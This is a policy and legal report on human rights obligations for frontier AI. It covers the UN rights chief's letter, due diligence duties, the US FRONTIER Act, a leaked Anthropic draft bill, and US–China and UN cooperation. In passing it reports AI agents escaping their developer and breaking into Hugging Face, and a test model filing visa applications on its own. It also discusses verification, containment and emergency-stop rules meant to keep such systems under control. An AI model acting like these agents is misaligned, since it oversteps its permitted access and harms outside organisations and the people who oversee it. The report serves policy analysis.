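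In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, an analysis for the University of Valladolid, García Salamanca traces this argument to two cases. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

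Neither case involved human rights treaties or computers, but the reasoning is useful. If a country must not knowingly let a factory poison its neighbour's fields, perhaps it must not let AI agents in a data centre attack its neighbour's hospitals. This would help the Brazilian, whose position is weak under the duty to protect. But the argument is by analogy, and a court might see important differences between pollution and software.

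The report also relies heavily on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. The court described "enhanced" due diligence, which includes thorough risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring and access to remedy. This is the newest part of the legal case, but it is weak in the two countries where Türk most needs it, because the United States has not accepted the court's jurisdiction and China is outside the region.

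OHCHR considers it enough that a State could have foreseen the harm. Researchers have documented biased and faulty AI decisions for years, so governments can't claim that such harm was unforeseeable. The report identifies other difficulties with AI, including opaque systems, errors that spread to a whole population and supply chains that cross many borders. A company might collect data in one country, train a model in another and sell it in a third, with no government overseeing the whole process.

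Its recommendations resemble the letter's. According to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, States should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI in real use, and supervisors in riskier areas should have powers to investigate and enforce. Another CADE Project summary, *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, stresses that a single assessment is not enough.

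The report is stricter than the letter about governments' own use of AI. States should not use an AI system in policing, border control, welfare or military work if they can't reduce its risks effectively, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. García Salamanca reads this as putting the burden on the State to show that a system is safe. The letter's reported requests mostly concern companies, so a minister who reads only the letter could miss what Türk's office had already said about States.

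### Organisations that buy AI

In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, looked at States and businesses that use AI without developing it. The report drew on more than 75 written submissions and dealt mostly with narrow systems built for particular tasks. Its findings apply better to the hospital in the example than to the company that made the agent. OHCHR covered companies that design and develop AI in another 2025 report, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*.

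Many businesses told the Working Group that they were only beginning to identify how their AI systems affected human rights. Some deny responsibility. When Spain's data protection authority fined the national football league over biometric identification in stadiums, the league replied that it was not the one processing the data. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* quotes the experts as saying that "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities." A State also keeps its own obligations when it hands a public service to a private company, which matters for Türk's example of essential services moving to AI platforms.

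A single hospital has little power over a frontier developer, especially when only a few companies sell what it needs. The Working Group suggests that buyers jointly demand better documentation before signing contracts. This could work well for ordinary safety features that many customers want. It is less promising for catastrophic risk, because a hospital has little reason to pay more for protection that would mostly benefit strangers.

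The Working Group also called for red lines, naming remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. These are ways governments and companies use AI on people. The list does not include an agent escaping from its developer's computers, which is the danger Türk described on 7 September. A country could therefore adopt all of these prohibitions and still have no rule about that danger.

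### Victims who cannot be named in advance

Critics can object that human rights law is made for cases with a victim, a wrongdoer and a harm that has already happened, such as when guards torture a prisoner or a landlord turns away a tenant. Nobody knows in advance who the victims of a runaway AI system will be, and by the time a court knows, it may be too late.

Human rights courts have dealt with part of this problem. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the State had violated the right to life by failing to act. The State had a duty to protect the residents even though the experts had not known which of them would die.

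The case supports Türk's demand for early action and shows why warnings matter. However, the court gave its judgment 11 years after the explosion. A judgment that late can still lead other cities to make their rubbish tips safe, but it would be useless against a disaster that happens only once. Regulators and companies would have to do the preventive work, with the courts in a secondary role.

Courts also have difficulty dealing with harm spread thinly over many people. A disinformation campaign may slightly mislead ten million voters without giving any of them a strong legal claim. OHCHR's June report recommends that States look for cumulative harm and harm to groups when they assess AI. Such assessments can reveal the problem even if no individual can sue over it.

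### The rights of future generations

According to Global Issues, Türk wrote that AI safety includes protecting future generations. But it is disputed whether people who do not yet exist can have rights now, and the main human rights treaties do not expressly give them any. Another difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a century later different people will have been born because of it. Those people can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

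The fullest legal reply is the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of human rights experts adopted in February 2023. The Principles argue that no human rights instrument limits rights to people alive today, and that human rights law already protects those who come later. Under the Principles, giving future people's lives less weight just because they come later is discrimination. The Principles also avoid much of Parfit's puzzle by referring to generations as well as individuals, since a State can owe clean water to whoever lives in a valley in 2150 without knowing who those people will be.

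The Maastricht Principles have less authority than the Guiding Principles because experts adopted them and States have not endorsed them in the same way. In the 2024 UN Declaration on Future Generations, governments promised to safeguard future people's needs and interests, which is weaker than recognising their rights.

The Maastricht Principles also fit some AI dangers better than others. They protect generations that will exist, so they apply well to a permanent surveillance state or to a world in which people have lost control of important decisions. They apply less well to extinction. If nobody is born after 2040, there are no future people whose rights have been violated, unless people have a right to be born, which few lawyers would accept. The legal case against extinction therefore has to rest mainly on the right to life of people alive now. That right is ample reason to prevent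 extinction, but it doesn't cover the loss of all later generations, which worries philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord most.

Türk can avoid some of these difficulties because the young adults he wrote about already exist and have rights. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar approach in 2021, when it ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law put off so many emission cuts until after 2030 that it threatened the later freedom of young people already alive. A court could reason the same way about an irreversible decision on AI, though it would need much better evidence about the consequences than anyone has now.

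### Due diligence as paperwork

The most practical objection to due diligence is that companies will hire consultants, produce a long report and change nothing. Due diligence is easy to imitate because companies are judged largely on their process. The Working Group found that more businesses were using AI to meet their human rights due diligence requirements and to screen their partners. That may help a small firm with no lawyer, but a company could also end up relying on one AI system to write reassuring reports about another.

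Making due diligence compulsory does not necessarily solve this. Since 2017, French law has required large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for human rights and the environment. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including its map of risks. The ruling showed that courts could enforce the law, but its immediate effect was to improve the written plan.

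OHCHR recommends independent audits, published impact assessments and a right for people to contest decisions that AI helped to make. The Working Group wants the burden of proof to move from victims to businesses and public authorities, because a patient can't be expected to reconstruct what an AI agent did inside a hospital's network. A company that might have to prove in court that its safeguards worked has a good reason to keep proper records and fix the faults it finds.

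It also helps to start due diligence before the product is finished. In July 2026, OHCHR's project on technology companies and the business network BSR launched a programme on building due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Engineers can change an agent's permissions fairly easily during design, while a report delivered the week before release will mostly describe decisions they have already made.

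Governments can treat due diligence as paperwork too. García Salamanca points out that OHCHR's June report offers no binding way to make an unwilling State comply and ends by recommending the office's advisory services. Those services can help a government that wants to protect people from AI, but one that doesn't can ignore both the report and the letter.

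## Rules in the host countries and agreement between them

By December 2026 neither of the main host States had turned Türk's requests into national law. The European Union had come closest, although most leading companies have their headquarters elsewhere.

The table compares existing law with what Türk wanted from host States. It leaves out bills that have not passed.

| | US federal law | California and New York | China | European Union |
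|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious-incident reporting** | The White House has called it mandatory since October 2026; no penalty announced | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours, from January 2027 | General cybersecurity rules, with deadlines of a few hours for larger incidents | Required for the most powerful models; the code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
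| **Independent verification with access to models** | Voluntary government reviews of new models | No compulsory outside audit | The State assesses public AI services before release; the assessor is not independent of the government | The European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it |
| **Mandatory human rights due diligence** | None for AI | None; companies must publish frameworks for catastrophic risk | None; some AI work needs an ethics review | Risk assessments for the most powerful models must consider fundamental rights; a wider duty on very large companies starts in 2029 |
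| **Sanctions** | No fines specific to frontier AI | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines, and orders to suspend a service | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Mandatory reports without a penalty

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. An executive order that President Trump signed earlier in 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The accord he signed with six companies in September is also voluntary. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, compares the accord to a match in which the players choose the referee.

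The White House became stricter about AI incidents in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had not processed any of them. A White House task force announced that AI companies must disclose and correct such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement.

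Companies may obey anyway, since the same government had delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. But the government could easily withdraw a duty based on a statement, and a company that disagreed could ask a court to decide whether it had broken any law.

The states have gone further. California's law, SB 53, matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires an outside audit. That requirement is the main addition in SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

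China's government has more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones, but it has mostly used that power for other purposes. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, which pays close attention to political content. Parts of this process could reveal dangerous capabilities, but it would do little for someone complaining about surveillance by the State.

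On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules cover any company that sells such a model in the European Union, including American companies. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft they published in June, which also covered jobs and cybersecurity. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

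The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it has done so. A "very large" developer, which has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

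The difference between these two checks is important. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had kept every promise in a useless framework.

The thresholds leave a gap because a company counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending figures. A start-up that raised $20 billion from investors, sold nothing and tried to build superintelligence in private would not qualify. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still order it to stop, but nobody would have to examine its safeguards first.

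Most of the bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition does not cover Türk's welfare claimant or people whose photographs end up in a face database. The bill would therefore address much of what he wrote about runaway agents but almost none of the present harm he described.

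#### The bill applied to Hugging Face

A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include "loss of control" of a model. That term is undefined, but OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would probably qualify.

The 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened, so it would not have started while OpenAI was unaware of the attack. A member of the public could also file a report, so Hugging Face could have alerted the government first.

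These reports are confidential. Commerce would send Congress only anonymous, combined figures once a year, starting in 2028, although state attorneys general could request the reports. This access would have given the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August a better source than press coverage. The arrangement falls short of the openness Türk asked for, since voters would learn how many incidents occurred but not who was responsible.

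#### Support and opposition

Supporters praise the bill's flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. Industry critics attacked the June draft for what one called an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises a more practical problem. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the job of writing the rules, licensing the verifiers and reading the reports, but creates the position in a single line of its definitions.

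The bill would also stop states from making new rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. States could still protect consumers and children, according to BillTrack50. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters says he prefers this to a "fifty-state patchwork". A strong national rule would be easier to follow and cover developers in every state, but if a later administration enforced it weakly, California could no longer step in.

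*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic sponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI measures had at least left committee that summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor.

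### How independent verification would work

The FRONTIER Act turns an idea close to Türk's request for verification into a procedure.

Private organisations would apply to Commerce for a licence to run tests. Each would have to describe its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A government body could do some of the testing instead. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

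The developer would choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill would therefore require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of verification, thinks this threat will make competing verifiers improve their methods. The threat may do little to prevent rare disasters, because a careless verifier could work for years before anything went wrong. Victims could not sue the verifier except for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

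The developer must give the verifier timely access to uncensored records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. This is in some ways broader than the access to models, documentation and test environments that Türk asked for, because it includes staff, and an engineer may mention a problem that isn't in any document. The requirement also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters if the greatest danger comes from AI that builds better AI.

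The reported wording of Türk's letter covers only capabilities, whereas the verifier in the bill mainly judges the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards. The bill's focus is also a weakness, because it is hard to judge a safeguard without knowing which capabilities it has to contain.

A company's model weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and a hostile government would want them. The developer can therefore impose confidentiality rules on the verifier, but only narrow ones, and the verifier's report must describe any important limit on what the verifier saw. The public gets a redacted version, but the government can demand the full report, so an official could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October review.

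Testers could also work on the developer's own premises, as the bill allows companies to require for the annual audits. This would mean fewer copies of a dangerous model and less risk from badly configured outside computers, like the ones in the Anthropic and Meta incidents. But the developer can watch the testers at work and may learn to prepare for them.

**What happens after a bad result.** A verifier must report at least every six months, to the developer and Commerce at the same time. If it finds a weakness, the bill sets these deadlines:

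1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it will do.
2. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion, and publishes the report with any permitted cuts.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it skips this process and refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

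The Secretary can then issue an emergency order that suspends the development, sale or internal use of the model. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Breaking an order could lead to fines of up to $10 million and criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

The bill is weaker when a verifier thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the danger isn't imminent. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file its response. Having inadequate safeguards is not itself a listed violation, although Commerce could write rules that require some corrections. In Europe, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which would take 300 days of continuous violation to reach under the American bill.

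#### What counts as safe enough

A verifier would have to find that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It would not have to find that a catastrophe was unlikely. This fills a gap in human rights due diligence, which does not set an acceptable level of risk, but Türk might not like how it does so. A verifier could approve a model with a real chance of killing thousands of people if it expected the same model to cure enough disease. The people who died might not be the ones who would have been cured, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the risk.

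The timetable is also a problem. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable one. Even if it issued that licence as soon as the rules were written, the first compulsory verification might start 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it would double five times in those 18 months, and models could handle tasks 32 times as long by the time verification began.

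### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill relies on outside evaluators, and developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had been promoting since June.

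The evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This seems likely, because a developer that can choose any evaluator has little reason to choose a demanding one.

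The government would also find it harder to stop a model. It could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds are nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

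Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model alone. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

It is reasonable to involve a court, because an official with the power to switch off a company's main product could use it to punish a political enemy. Anthropic had already had to suspend two models that summer. A human rights lawyer would normally want a judge to check such a power. But a judge can review an order after it takes effect, and requiring review beforehand could be far too slow to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act gets this roughly right by letting the Secretary immediately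 issue a provisional order that can later be limited or set aside.

Hashim also thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. Two of those subjects are close to what worried Türk on 7 September, so combining the drafts might produce a better law than either.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to revise it. In its February policy, Anthropic had recommended that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. The draft bill kept the third parties but removed most of what would give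 their judgments any effect.

### Can one country govern AI?

Türk wrote that "no country can govern this technology alone", but that is true of only some of his requests. The United States could require incident reports and outside testing from every AI company in California without other countries' agreement, and most of the world would be safer for it, but it could not require the same of a company in Hangzhou.

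He feared a race to the bottom. It resembles the two-company game, with governments in place of companies. Suppose the United States makes developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and China doesn't. American companies complain that they are falling behind, and Congress shortens the wait to 30 days. Chinese companies then cite the shorter American wait when their own government considers a rule. Neither government wants weak rules, but each has a reason to make its own slightly weaker than the other's.

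Such pressure exists, since Trump rejected a slowdown to keep the American lead. The 2026 declaration signed by the Elders and others rejects the argument that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. Competition does not excuse a government from protecting people, but governments still have an incentive to avoid slowing down.

American states have recently tightened their AI rules rather than racing to the bottom. California required companies to publish their safety frameworks, New York passed a similar law, and Illinois added independent audits. IAPP notes that the sponsors of the federal draft then expanded on the Illinois idea. Companies did not leave California to escape SB 53, presumably because their staff and investors are there and because the law would still have applied to them if they sold their models in the state. The European Union likewise requires companies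 that want European customers to follow its rules, wherever their engineers work.

This upward pressure works best on products. A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to build the next one has no customers for it, so the threat of losing a market has little effect. In practice, only the country where the company operates can inspect its computers or stop the work. This is the best argument for Türk's claim that host States have "a particular obligation", and it applies to the stage of development that alarmed Amodei and Hubinger.

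### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Their officials held the two countries' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this limits how either country's companies train or test frontier models, and the two governments have no publicly known binding agreement on that subject.

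Both governments would probably want an agent that escaped from a laboratory to be caught quickly, whichever country it came from. But each would suspect the other of using an agreement to slow its rival down. Checking compliance is also much harder than counting missiles. A training run happens in a building full of ordinary-looking servers, and an inspector with enough access to verify it might also be able to copy it.

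They could start with less sensitive subjects. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding at sea, without limiting how many either side built. An AI equivalent might require each country to warn the other when an agent from one of its companies attacks computers abroad. Türk's request for incident reporting would help, because a government can only warn others about attacks it knows of. Each country could also apply the same tests to its own companies and share the methods while keeping the models secret. The two countries' results would then be comparable if both reported them honestly, though either government could still lie.

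### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel summarises the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. Its members serve for three years, and no more than two can share a nationality or employer. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI.

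The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials argued that the panel exceeded the UN's role and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and he repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026.

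Part of this objection is serious. Every State has one vote in the General Assembly, including States that want AI rules to help them censor their critics, and a global regulator could be slow and hard to replace. But neither new body regulates anyone. The panel publishes a report and the meeting ends in a summary, which is far from centralised control.

The panel did respectable work in its first five months, producing a preliminary report that gave governments a shared account of the evidence in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva in July. The Dialogue is designed to have a more modest output, with its co-chairs writing a summary instead of asking governments to negotiate commitments. After it meets again in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs are due to look for common understandings that can contribute to a wider UN review of digital policy. Even if everything goes well, this process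 will not produce binding rules soon.

In its submission to the Dialogue, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) asked what leverage exists "when major AI companies decline to participate or comply", and warned that a system with no answer would lack credibility. The UN has no such leverage of its own. Leverage over OpenAI lies with the United States, California and large markets such as the EU.

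The Security Council can bind every member State. In 2004 it required all of them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and it could in principle do something similar for dangerous AI. On 23 September 2026, nine days after Türk's letter, AI company leaders including Sam Altman urged the Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. They warned of systems that escape human control, help people make biological weapons or concentrate power in too few hands. However, the United States and China can both veto the Council's resolutions, so this route, which has the most legal force, depends on the same two governments as every other route.

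### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026. They included scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Türk took up the idea in his speech of 7 September 2026. By early December, no such global agreement was publicly known.

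Red lines are difficult to draft. A vague rule like "No AI that escapes human control" is easier to sign, but it describes an outcome, and a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will cross that line. A more precise rule like "No training run above a certain size without an outside test" is much easier to check and enforce, but it may forbid some harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones.

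Governments also disagree about which uses of AI are wrong. Since February 2025 the EU has banned several, including social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. China, which uses facial recognition widely in policing, is unlikely to accept strict global limits on surveillance. Agreement would be easier where the host States already share an interest. Both have said that people must control nuclear weapons, and both belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. A rule against releasing AI that gives serious help in making a biological weapon would extend that treaty commitment, but it would not address the privacy concerns in Türk's letter.

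### Replies to the letter

No government is known to have replied publicly to Türk's letter. Some may have answered privately, as governments often do with UN human rights officials. The White House's demand for reporting in October resembles one of his requests, but Anthropic's disclosure prompted it, and the account of the demand does not mention Türk.

The Human Rights Council was already dealing with AI when Türk wrote his letter. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported on 7 September that several AI initiatives were reaching the Council as countries competed to shape global rules. No resolution from that session, or from the General Assembly's autumn meetings, is known to have adopted the letter's requests.
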